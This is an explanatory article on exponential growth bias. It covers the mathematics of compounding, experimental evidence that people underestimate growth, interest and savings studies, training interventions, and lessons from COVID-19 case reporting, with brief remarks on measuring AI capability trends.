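# Exponential growth bias and communicating trends rather than current levels

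## What is exponential growth, and how can a low current level mislead?

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period, so the amount added keeps rising. Savings at compound interest grow this way, as do bacteria in a fresh culture and many epidemics in their early weeks. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such growth, often by assuming that the same amount is added each period. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It became important to public policy in early 2020, when governments and newspapers had to describe COVID-19 case counts that rose from a handful to thousands within weeks. The bias is also relevant to reporting on artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI abilities are rising fast while their measured effects in practice are still small.

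The *level* of a quantity is its value on one date. Its *trend* is how fast and in which direction it is changing over several dates. Even an accurate level may be a poor guide to next month, because it doesn't show the trend.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, give the example of an author who writes five pages a day: the manuscript is 5 pages long, then 10, then 15. If N₀ is the starting value and a is the amount added per period, the value after t periods is

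N(t) = N₀ + at

In exponential growth the addition is a fixed share of whatever is already there. That share is the *growth rate*, r, and the formula becomes

N(t) = N₀(1 + r)ᵗ

With a growth rate of 26% a day, r is 0.26 and each day's value is 1.26 times the value of the day before. The *doubling time*, T, is how long the quantity takes to double. Doubling means that (1 + r)ᵀ = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

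T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 26% a day therefore has a doubling time of 3.0 days, and growth of 9% a day has one of 8.0 days. The starting value has dropped out of the formula: 10 cases take as long to become 20 as 10,000 take to become 20,000. For mental arithmetic Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, recommend the "rule of 72", which divides 72 by the growth rate in percent. It gives 8 days for a rate of 9% and a slightly short 2.8 days for 26%.

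Suppose a country has 100 cases of a disease and the number doubles every 3 days. After 30 days, the number will have doubled ten times, which multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to give 102,400 cases. If the number instead rose by 100 every 3 days, it would reach 1,100 after 30 days. Yet both countries would have 200 cases after the first 3 days. After 6 days, they would have 400 and 300, a difference that late reporting could easily hide.

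Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period, even if that percentage is small. The Conversation's *Coronavirus is growing exponentially* gives the example of £100 in a savings account at 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes more than 900 years to reach £1 million. Schonger and Sele think confusing "exponential" with "fast" is potentially dangerous, because people who expect exponential growth to look fast may fail to recognise it in its early stages. A quantity can also accelerate without growing exponentially. The series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 adds more at each step, but the percentage added falls from 300% to 56%.

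Britain's early COVID-19 figures show how far a correct level can mislead. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford, lists the confirmed cases in the month before the lockdown announcement of 23 March 2020. The total was 11 on 23 February and 47 on 29 February. An official who continued those two figures in a straight line, at 6 cases a day, would have expected about 185 cases by 23 March. The total that day was 12,647, because cases were doubling about every 2.8 days. The National Health Service had over 100,000 hospital beds, which at the end of February might have seemed enough for months or years. At that pace, four more doublings after 23 March, or about eleven days, would have brought more COVID-19 admissions than there were beds. The count covered only hospital patients and went by the date of the report, but comparing the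 29 February figure with earlier ones would have been enough to show the danger.

Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, imagines a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after about 46 minutes, but ten minutes before that, the water takes up only roughly a thousandth of it.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

On a *linear scale*, equal distances along the axis stand for equal additions, so the step from 0 to 100 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 1,100. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The table shows the two series from the example and the height at which the doubling series would appear on two graphs, each 100 millimetres tall. The linear axis runs from 0 to 102,400 and the logarithmic axis from 100 to 102,400.

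| Day | Cases, adding 100 every 3 days | Cases, doubling every 3 days | Height of doubling series, linear scale | Height of doubling series, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 12 | 500 | 1,600 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 18 | 700 | 6,400 | 6.3 mm | 60 mm |
| 24 | 900 | 25,600 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 30 | 1,100 | 102,400 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

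On the linear graph, the line stays near the bottom for more than two weeks and then rises steeply, although the growth rate never changes. On the logarithmic graph, it rises 10 millimetres with each doubling, so it forms a straight line whose steepness depends on the growth rate. The series that adds 100 cases every 3 days is straight on the linear graph, but on the logarithmic graph it flattens, rising 10 millimetres in the first 3 days and just over 1 millimetre in the last 3.

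Growth is exponential if the logarithm of the quantity, plotted against time, follows a straight line. CEBM plotted the British figures this way and found an approximately straight line with a slope of 0.251 per day. Dividing ln 2 by that slope gives the doubling time of about 2.8 days.

### Limits and the S-shaped curve

No epidemic can follow the formula for long. If the 102,400 cases in the example kept doubling every 3 days, they would exceed the world's population in about seven weeks. Infections slow down as fewer people remain to be infected, or earlier if people change their behaviour, as they did in Britain. Growth of this kind often follows an S-shaped curve, which steepens until it reaches a bend (the *inflection point*) and then flattens towards a ceiling. Only one phase of this growth is exponential.

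The standard S-shaped curve is the *logistic curve*. It comes from the equation

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L)

in which dN/dt is the speed of growth, k is a constant that sets the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While N is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is practically that of exponential growth. At 1% of the ceiling the bracket is still 0.99. At half the ceiling it is 0.5, the quantity is adding more per day than it ever will again, and from there the curve bends over.

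Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data from an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, contain plenty of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling or when the curve will bend. They construct four curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, that follow the same exponential until each reaches half its own ceiling. Before a curve reaches that point, no amount of accurate data could distinguish it from those with higher ceilings. Real growth may not follow such exact curves, but measurement noise makes the problem worse.

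Forecasters who fit an S-shaped curve tend to place the bend too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite the geologist M. King Hubbert, who in 1956 expected world oil production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later forecasts of an imminent peak that production went on to exceed. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. The review *Forecasting* (2020) attributes part of the error to the fitting procedure, which flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow.

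In a recent example from AI, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The data were *time horizons*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The fit placed the bend in the curve, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, about five months before the release of the newest model in the data. Ge and colleagues did not offer this as a firm forecast, and they accepted that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth. The plateau has not come, and in November 2026 METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were still reporting fast gains in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This does not justify extending an exponential curve indefinitely, because a forecaster can estimate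 the growth rate fairly well from early data without knowing how long that growth will last.

### Three errors

People can misjudge a small but growing number in at least three ways, and exponential growth bias is only one of them. Suppose a resident of the country with 100 cases learns that the number doubles every 3 days and guesses that it will reach 1,100 in a month. The resident expects growth but underestimates it, which is exponential growth bias. The error can be very large. When Schonger and Sele asked students how many cases there would be after 30 days if 974 cases grew by 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000, while the correct answer was about a million.

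Another resident sees the count every morning and never notices that it is rising, because each day's figure is close to the last. This failure to notice slow change has nothing to do with compounding, and it can also happen to someone living beside a river that rises by a centimetre a day. A minister who hears "100 cases" and plans for 100 cases is treating today's level as a forecast. He may understand compound interest well and would perhaps do the calculation correctly if asked, but he has not thought to find out how fast the number is growing.

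In practice, it is easy to confuse miscalculating exponential growth with not projecting growth at all. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites President Trump's fixation on the low number of early American infections as a striking example of exponential growth bias. It may be one, but his remarks about the count are consistent with either error. To find out which he was making, one would have to give him the growth rate and ask him to estimate the number of infections at a later date, as experiments on the bias do.

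The distinction matters because a remedy for one error may not help with another. A doubling time may help someone who miscalculates compound growth, while someone who mistook the current level for a forecast may only need to see last week's figure beside today's. Teichman and Zamir give a similar warning about retirement savings, where people both underestimate compounding and put off saving. Schemes that commit savers in advance may reduce procrastination but worsen the harm from exponential growth bias.

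### Trials, control groups and non-significant results

With AI, evidence about the trend and the current level often comes from different kinds of study. Models keep improving on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare them, and they outscore experts in several areas of biology. Yet a trial of novices using models in a laboratory may find that the models help little. Both results can be right, because test tasks can differ from real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the organisation's test tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. Case counts also have a consistent unit, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of heat. Whether AI progress is "exponential" therefore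 depends partly on what is measured.

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so that the groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else that might affect the outcome. The *control group* goes without whatever is being tested, and its results show roughly what would have happened anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models, while the 76 in the control group could use the internet with AI models blocked. All of them attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Uplift* is the difference AI makes to such people's performance, compared with other resources. A *wet-lab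 trial* measures uplift in physical laboratory work instead of in written answers.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not *statistically significant*, meaning chance alone could easily have produced it. Hong and colleagues calculated a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would still occur about three times in four. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its P value is below 0.05.

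The lack of a significant result does not show that AI help had no effect, because with only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times that in the control group, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Participants worked between June and August 2025 with the models available then, so the trial gives only an uncertain estimate of uplift at that time. Measuring a trend would require comparable trials with later models.

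## How much do people underestimate compounding growth?

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people rising yearly figures, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate a later one. Each number in that series is about 2.72 times the one before it, so the figure five years after 148 would be 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants gave estimates below half the value that Wagenaar and Sagaria took as correct.

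A fairly small misjudgement of the growth rate is enough to produce such an answer. Multiplying 148 by 2.37 five times gives roughly 11,013, which is half of 22,026. Someone who took the yearly multiplier from the first two figures, 3 and 7, would get about 10,200 and be among the 90%. The percentage is therefore evidence that underestimation was common, but little evidence of how severe it was.

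### A growth factor that is too small

Wagenaar and his co-authors described the answers with a simple model. Suppose a series follows y = e^(bx), where e is the constant 2.718, x counts the years and b sets the speed of growth. Each year then multiplies the quantity by e^b. According to the model, people continue the series as if the yearly multiplier were

αe^(βb)

Here β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. It would be 1 for someone who judged the growth correctly and 0 for someone whose answer did not depend on the growth rate. The other parameter, α, reflects a general willingness to give large numbers. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, put α at 1.0 or slightly above and β typically below 0.2.

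In the series above, b is 1 and the true multiplier is e. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the perceived multiplier is e^0.2, or 1.22. Over five years the quantity grows by a factor of e⁵, or 148, but a person would perceive a factor of only e¹, or 2.7. If the quantity starts at 148, they would expect it to reach about 400 instead of 22,026.

That is lower than a straight line would give. The last yearly increase in the series was 93, and adding 93 a year for five years leads to 613. But if α is 1.1 instead of 1, the model's answer rises to about 650, so people who multiply by too small a factor can give nearly the same answers as people who add. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people were multiplying, because participants who extrapolated one year at a time applied the same multiplier at every step. In their view, people recognise that they should multiply but misjudge the size of the multiplier.

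### Falling series and extra data points

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, tested whether people estimate exponential growth better when it is presented as a decline. Population growth can be presented as a fall in square miles per person, and inflation as a fall in the petrol that a dollar buys. The researchers gave 21 falling series for 1971 to 1975 to 35 students in Utrecht, who had 30 seconds to make an intuitive estimate for each. One group predicted the figure for 1980, and the other predicted the year in which the series would reach a given level.

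The students made much smaller errors with the falling series. In the first group, β for the median student was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct predictions. The second group did even better. For a series that starts at 25,000 and falls by 59% a year, the fitted model puts the median student's estimate for 1980 at about 24, three times the correct value of about 8. In a rising series with the same exponent, a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would make the estimate 37 times too low. Timmers and Wagenaar pointed out that most of a fall has already happened by the time people start extrapolating, and that estimates can't go below zero, which limits the error.

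The same result appeared, but more weakly, with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge first. The two curves always reached it at the same time, but the students chose the one that was levelling off over the one that was getting steeper 67% of the time.

Seeing more data made estimates worse in the 1978 experiment. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of growth. One student might see 3, 20 and 148, and another 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. The correct continuation of this series was about 8,100. The fitted model predicts estimates of roughly 780 from students who saw three points, 440 from those who saw five and 320 from those who saw seven.

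The students with fewer points were more willing to write down a large number, but they were no more sensitive to growth, since β was close to zero in every group. Wagenaar and Timmers suggested that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring figures, which shrink as the figures move closer together. They had already seen the effect in experiments without numbers, and their 1979 study of a pond filling with duckweed was part of the same line of work. Daily reporting of a growing quantity could therefore make the growth less noticeable than weekly reporting, although these experiments did not test news reports.

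### How much of the early evidence survives?

According to a 2022 re-examination, the 1975 study was seriously flawed, so its 90% figure is weak evidence on its own. One difficulty with such experiments, in dispute since 1977, is that five numbers do not determine the sixth. The psychologist G. V. Jones proposed that people fit a polynomial to the numbers, a curve built from powers of x such as x² and x³. The simplest polynomial through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches 4,353 five years later, a fifth of the exponential value. A participant who continued the series this way would have made no arithmetic mistake, but the answer would have counted as a severe underestimate.

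Jones's explanation implied that people would give higher answers when they saw more points, and the 1978 experiment found the opposite. But that result did not settle how people arrive at their estimates. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the exponential model but conceded that the existing data could not strictly test it against the polynomial one. Under either model, his own experiment led to the same practical conclusion that people used to high inflation extrapolate better, though their estimates are still too low.

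Participants may also have reasonably doubted that anything would grow 148-fold in five years. In later experiments, the Dutch group addressed this by telling students to assume that nothing would interrupt the process, but the growth was still extremely steep. In the 1978 series, the quantity multiplied by between 2.7 and 5 at each step, and students had 20 seconds per problem. These conditions make it unwise to apply a β of 0.2 to a savings account or a slow epidemic.

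Later researchers reached the same general finding as the 1975 study using their own data and different methods. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extrapolate trends in scatterplots. They continued linear trends accurately and almost without bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. This makes it unlikely that people are just bad at extrapolation or cautious about every forecast. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports marked underestimation among about 120 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. Schonger and Sele told their students the growth rate, so only one continuation of the series could have been correct.

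### Interest, debt and savings

Compound interest provides a cleaner test because the bank states the growth rate and the customer only has to apply it. Economists took up the subject after Stango and Zinman (2009) used a question from the 1977 and 1983 US Surveys of Consumer Finances to measure the bias indirectly. The question described a debt and its monthly repayments over a year, and 98% of respondents underestimated the interest rate these implied.

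People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had lower net worth, but their long-term debt was no different. In a later paper, Stango and Zinman (2011) found that the gap in loan rates between the most and least biased borrowers narrowed where authorities enforced a law on disclosing annual rates, which suggests lenders had been charging biased borrowers more.

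The survey question is a rough measure, though. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that it was a single question with no reward for accuracy, and people may have answered from their ideas of what loans usually cost. Exponential growth bias can also push the answer in opposite directions. A biased person would overestimate the monthly rate that the repayments imply, then underestimate the yearly rate it compounds to. Levy and Tasoff's model predicts that the second error would be larger for the loans in the survey.

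That model has one parameter, accuracy, written here as A. It treats people as if they thought only part of their interest would earn further interest, while the rest went under the mattress. If P is the starting sum, r the growth rate and t the number of periods, they perceive the final value as

V = P[(1 + Ar)ᵗ + (1 − A)rt]

When A = 1, the second term disappears and the formula gives the correct compound growth. When A = 0, it becomes P(1 + rt), which is linear growth. The model also gives the right answer after a single period for any A, because no compounding has happened yet. The earlier model, with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1, predicts that people underestimate even then.

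To measure A, Levy and Tasoff invited 990 members of a representative panel of American households, and 569 took part. The first question described an asset worth $100 that grew by 10% each period, and asked what fixed sum would equal its value after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while someone with A = 0 would say $300. Participants had a week to complete the study, could use a calculator or ask a friend, and earned up to $0.80 for each answer close to the truth.

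Levy and Tasoff estimated A for 561 people from ten such questions. The median was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of $375 on the first question. A third of the sample (184 people) had an estimated A of zero, meaning they ignored compounding altogether, and only 4% (23 people) were fully accurate. On the questions where the bias should lead to underestimates, the median participant's answers averaged about 60% of the correct value.

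The estimates were fairly stable, since 62% of the people with A = 0 in the untreated group had A = 0 again on a second set of questions. The result was not mainly due to people who could not work out a percentage. About three quarters correctly answered that $100 growing at 4% would be worth $104 after one period, and excluding the rest made little difference to the findings.

People also neglected compounding when asked about assets that both gain and lose value. If an asset gains 10% and then loses 10%, it ends at 99% of its starting value, but a person who adds the percentages will think nothing has changed. Levy and Tasoff asked participants about an asset whose percentage changes had a positive average but left its value exactly where it started after compounding. 58% thought it would grow, 22% thought it would shrink and 20% correctly answered that its value would not change.

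The findings on falling values are harder to reconcile with the Dutch results. In an earlier version of their paper, Levy and Tasoff (2012) describe an asset that loses 10% a year. It keeps 59% of its value after five years, but someone who ignores compounding expects 50%. In their survey, about twice as many people underestimated a shrinking asset's value as overestimated it, whereas the students in the 1977 experiment mostly made predictions that were too high for falling series. The difference may come from the task, because the Americans knew the percentage and had to apply it, while the students had to work out the rate of decline from a row of figures.

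Levy and Tasoff could match 296 of their participants to their savings and investment records. Among people of similar income, age, education and household size, accounting for compounding fully rather than ignoring it was associated with 55% to 90% more assets, depending on how the researchers weighted the sample. The average difference was around $90,000. The bias could lower savings by making saving look less rewarding and debt look cheaper. But the survey data can't establish that the bias has this effect, and Levy and Tasoff acknowledge that people might instead learn about compounding because they have money to invest.

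Retirement saving gives compounding more time to work than most decisions do. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years, so they grossly underestimated the final balance. People also make mistakes about savings that have nothing to do with compounding. When Levy and Tasoff asked what a series of regular deposits would be worth, a third of the answers were less than the total deposited.

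### The size of the error and its exceptions

The size of the error depends on the growth rate and on how far ahead people have to look, so no single percentage describes the bias. The table applies Levy and Tasoff's formula to several cases. Each entry is the factor by which the quantity grows.

| Growth per period | Periods | True growth | Perceived at median accuracy (A = 0.53) | Perceived as linear (A = 0) |
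|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.65 | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 20 | 6.73 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| 9% | 30 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 26% | 30 | 1,026 | 52 | 8.8 |

In the first row, a person who ignores compounding is only 2% too low, which would rarely matter. In the last row, a person of median accuracy expects about a twentieth of the true growth. The length of the period matters too. Levy and Tasoff mention a British payday lender that advertised loans at "1 percent per day", which is 365% a year without compounding and 3,778% with it.

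Schonger and Sele's experiment with Swiss students offers a rough check on the last two rows. For 974 cases growing by 9% a day, the American median implies an answer of about 5,200, close to the students' median of 5,000. At 26% a day, it implies about 50,000, but the students' median was 15,000. The formula seems to work well for moderate growth but to understate the error for very fast growth, at least when people answer by intuition. The share of students who underestimated also rose with the growth rate, from 65% to 90%.

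Educated people also show the bias. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between A and education, age, race or sex, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Keren's finding about inflation suggests that long exposure to compounding reduces the bias more than general education does, but only to a limited extent.

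The way researchers present growth can greatly affect how accurately people estimate it. Showing people a falling series reduced the error in Utrecht, and fewer of Schonger and Sele's students underestimated the spread of a disease when they knew its doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* came close to the correct values. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people who used a logarithmic graph overestimated future growth instead.

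A calculator should remove the problem whenever the growth rate is known. The 6% of Levy and Tasoff's participants who said they had used an online calculator had a median A of 0.96, against 0.56 for the rest, although they may already have been better with numbers. All participants were free to use a calculator and had a small financial incentive to do so. An experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that people strongly overestimate the accuracy of their own answers, so few may have felt they needed one.

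## Why do people make this error, and does teaching correct it?

People might underestimate exponential growth for at least three reasons. They may struggle with the arithmetic, or they may extend a rising curve in the wrong shape, for instance as a straight line. They may also not understand compounding. A calculator helps only with the arithmetic, because someone who doesn't understand compounding would enter the wrong sum. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by removing one difficulty at a time. On a graph, people can extrapolate without arithmetic. With a calculator, people who know the method should get the right answer, so any large errors that remain must have another cause.

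### Misreading a curve

Ciccione and colleagues varied four things in their scatterplot experiment: whether the trend was linear or exponential, whether the vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, whether the data points lay exactly on the curve or scattered around it, and whether participants answered by pointing to a place on the graph or by giving a number.

People underestimated noisy exponential growth whether they answered by pointing or by giving a number. Pointing requires no calculation and no large numbers, so at least part of the error must arise earlier, when people look at the data and decide how the curve continues. The effect of noise supports this, because participants judged growth about right with both kinds of answer when the points lay exactly on an exponential curve. They could continue an exponential curve if they recognised it, but scattered points made it harder to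 recognise.

To explain the answers, Ciccione and colleagues used a model of an observer who chooses the most likely curve for the data but sometimes mistakes a noisy exponential for a quadratic, a curve like 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Suppose three readings are 4, 8 and 16. If the quantity is doubling, the next reading will be 32. The quadratic through the same points gives 28, and a little scatter would hide the difference. Five steps after 16, however, the doubling series reaches 512, the quadratic 116, and a straight line through the last two points 56. Jones similarly proposed that people fit polynomials to rows of figures, but in this model the mistake happens only with noisy data, and only sometimes.

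People take a curve's shape into account when they extend it, rather than just continuing its final slope in a straight line. Dehaene's lecture series *La perception des graphiques* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with straight, bent, quadratic and wave-shaped curves that all had the same slope at their right-hand end. Continuing that slope would have given the same answer for every curve, but participants' answers depended on the shape. In the 2022 experiment, the logarithmic scale also reduced the underestimation, which fits the same explanation because the scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people continue straight lines accurately. Participants who knew more mathematics were also less biased.

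Ciccione (2026), in *La cognition mathematique*, concludes that the bias seems to occur only with noisy graphs, and advises journalists and scientists to draw the fitted curve as well as the data. That conclusion may go too far, because students in *Is my visualization better than yours?* saw smooth curves of invented COVID-19 cases in three countries on a linear axis and still forecast too few for the Czech Republic. The correct answer was 640, but the average forecast was 282 among humanities students and 414 among computer science students. The students also had to work out that the Czech outbreak was following Spain's large one rather than Finland's small one, so some of the error may have had nothing to do with the shape of the curve. Drawing a fitted exponential can also mislead, since it makes growth look exponential even if another curve would fit the data equally well.

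### Arithmetic or understanding

When people know the growth rate, they don't have to recognise a curve. Henning Cordes, Bryan Foltice and Thomas Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked 76 business students in Germany 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. They classed the error that the calculator removed as arithmetic and the rest as conceptual, which includes both misunderstanding compounding and losing track of a complicated problem. After each answer, the students estimated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct figure. The table gives the averages as "confidence".

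| Type of question | Within 10%, no calculator | Confidence, no calculator | Within 10%, with calculator | Confidence, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One growing sum | 11% | 42% | 89% | 89% |
| Two growing sums, added or subtracted | 5% | 32% | 87% | 83% |
| Two rates combined, such as returns and fees | 8% | 34% | 78% | 80% |
| Savings plan with yearly deposits | 2% | 36% | 10% | 59% |

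For a lump sum, the calculator removed nearly all the large errors, so most of those errors were arithmetic. For the savings plan it made little difference, because few students knew how to do the calculation, even though they had studied compound interest the year before and most had got full marks on a short financial literacy test.

The general public has more trouble with the concept. In *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, Foltice (2025) gave a calculator to 354 American adults, who answered only 37.5% of savings questions and 29.5% of inflation questions correctly, though by a stricter standard than the 10% margin. More than half (188) calculated no answers correctly. One question asked what a $30,000 car would cost after 30 years of 10% inflation. The correct answer is $523,482. The median answer was $120,000 without a calculator, which is what adding $3,000 a year gives,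 and only $150,000 with one.

People therefore seem to make different mistakes when they are told a growth rate than when they see a noisy graph. When told the rate, many add the same amount each year. Those who misread the graph as a quadratic expect growth to speed up, but not by enough.

### Why people do not ask for help

The German students working without a calculator gave themselves a 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct answer, but only 8% of their answers were. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) measured this kind of overconfidence in dollars. Students at the Claremont Colleges in California answered 32 questions and could earn up to $25, depending on their accuracy on one question a computer picked at random. Beforehand, they stated the most they would pay for the correct answer to each question, under rules that gave them no reason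 to understate it.

The 48 students who worked without help gave answers worth about $11.30 on average, so receiving the correct answer would have earned them about $13.70 more. They offered less than $6 for it. By this measure, 86% of them were overconfident.

People decide whether to seek help by judging how wrong they are likely to be, and someone who thinks savings grow in a straight line will find the straight-line answer convincing. Experience may be slow to correct them, since a saver can take decades to discover that a forecast was too low. Levy and Tasoff argue that financial advisers have not eliminated the bias because the people who would gain most from advice see the least reason to pay for it. In their experiment, the most biased students were also the most overconfident. This result follows partly from the measure, because a student who answers every question perfectly cannot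 count as overconfident.

People also misjudge which kind of help they need. A spreadsheet did not significantly improve the Claremont students' earnings, yet those who received it had offered an average of $4.59 for it. On nearly half the questions, students valued the spreadsheet as highly as the correct answer. The German students offered €8.65 for a calculator on the savings-plan questions, where it was worth €1.62 to them, and offered about the same for every other type of question. Their offers depended mostly on how unsure they felt.

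Cordes, Foltice and Langer suggest warning people, just before they make a financial decision, that their intuition is unreliable. A warning might lead more people to look for help, but it would not necessarily improve their guesses. Schonger and Sele found the bias in highly educated participants who already knew about it.

### Tutorials and training

After the first round of questions, Foltice gave all his participants a tutorial that took 5 to 10 minutes. About half of them experimented with an interactive spreadsheet, and the others learned the compound growth formula. He measured their bias with a number, θ, that is 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the straight-line answer, the reverse of Levy and Tasoff's A. If r is the growth rate and t the number of periods, a person with bias θ expects a gain, as a multiple of the starting sum, of

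(rt)^θ × [(1 + r)^t − 1]^(1 − θ)

At 10% a year for 30 years, the true gain is 16.4 times the starting sum and the straight-line gain is 3 times. A person with a θ of 0.5 would expect a gain of 7 times.

Without a calculator, the median θ fell after the tutorial from 1 to 0 on inflation questions, but only from 0.85 to 0.66 on savings questions. Some participants overcorrected, and the average θ on the inflation questions fell to −0.19, which means the estimates were now somewhat too high. With a calculator or spreadsheet, the share of correct answers to the 30-year questions rose from 33.5% to 64%. The calculator and spreadsheet tutorials reduced the bias about equally, although the spreadsheet group got more answers exactly right (68% against 60.5%).

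These are large gains for such a short lesson, but every group in the experiment received a tutorial, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The second round also repeated the $30,000 starting sum, the growth rates and the 30-year period. The tutorial had just shown participants that $30,000 at 8% grows to $352,112 in 32 years, and they may have used that figure as a reference point. Foltice did not test whether the improvement lasted.

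There is some evidence that learning the formula helps with other problems. According to Foltice, German students who learned it in his 2017 experiment with Langer also made smaller errors without a calculator and on questions about repaying loans. But *Misperception of Exponential Growth* cites the same experiment as showing that a calculator made answers to some problems worse, because students trusted a flawed formula over common sense.

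Training people to read graphs helped some more than others. The students in *Is my visualization better than yours?* studied two slides about the graph they had just used. For the logarithmic graph, the slides explained that each labelled step multiplied the value by ten and that the smaller marks between steps were unevenly spaced. The share of students who could read a value off the graph rose from 35% to 89% in computer science, but only from 50% to 58% in the humanities. For the linear graph, the slides explained that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. The average Czech forecast, which should have been 640, then rose from 414 to 615 among the computer science students and from 282 to 406 among the humanities students.

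The two groups had not differed significantly before the training, so a mathematical education seems to have helped mainly by making the instructions easier to use. Right after the training, all the students answered the same questions about the same data, on graphs with extra gridlines and labels. Their improvement could therefore be partly due to the clearer graphs, and it may not carry over to new graphs.

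Other attempts have had mixed results. A simple graphical lesson had no effect on the bias in Levy and Tasoff's representative American sample. In *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019), McGowan, Lunn and Robertson let people in Dublin practise with a pension calculator. This partly reduced their underestimation, mostly among those who had more education and no pension. The paper also describes a field study in China by Song, in which financial education improved people's understanding of compound interest and raised their later pension contributions. Those contributions are better evidence of a lasting effect than an immediate retest, although people may have saved more for reasons other than a better grasp of growth.

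### Experience and expertise

In a 1983 study, Keren asked Israelis and Canadians to estimate future prices from a given inflation rate. The Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, underestimated less. A further experiment after Israel changed its currency unit gave the same result. Keren could not randomly assign people to countries, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

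Living through a brief period of inflation may not be enough to correct the error. US inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, yet Foltice's participants were more biased on inflation questions than on savings questions that required the same calculation.

Experts can avoid the bias on average and still be far off individually. McGowan and colleagues gave 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, nearly all of them academic researchers, 30 seconds to estimate without a calculator what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5% interest. The median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322. But about a quarter answered €2,500, the straight-line figure, or less, and another quarter answered roughly €17,000 or more. Many evidently knew to go above the straight line but not how far. Even someone who knows about the bias would do better to calculate the answer than to adjust a guess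 upwards.

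## Did correcting beliefs about COVID-19 growth change support for restrictions?

### Case counts in March 2020

On 9 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson (2020), announced in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* that four people in the country had died of the disease. This was a cumulative count, which includes every death recorded so far, while a daily count includes only new cases or deaths. As long as an outbreak grows exponentially, both counts have the same doubling time. But a cumulative count can't fall, so a daily count shows much sooner when an outbreak has begun to shrink.

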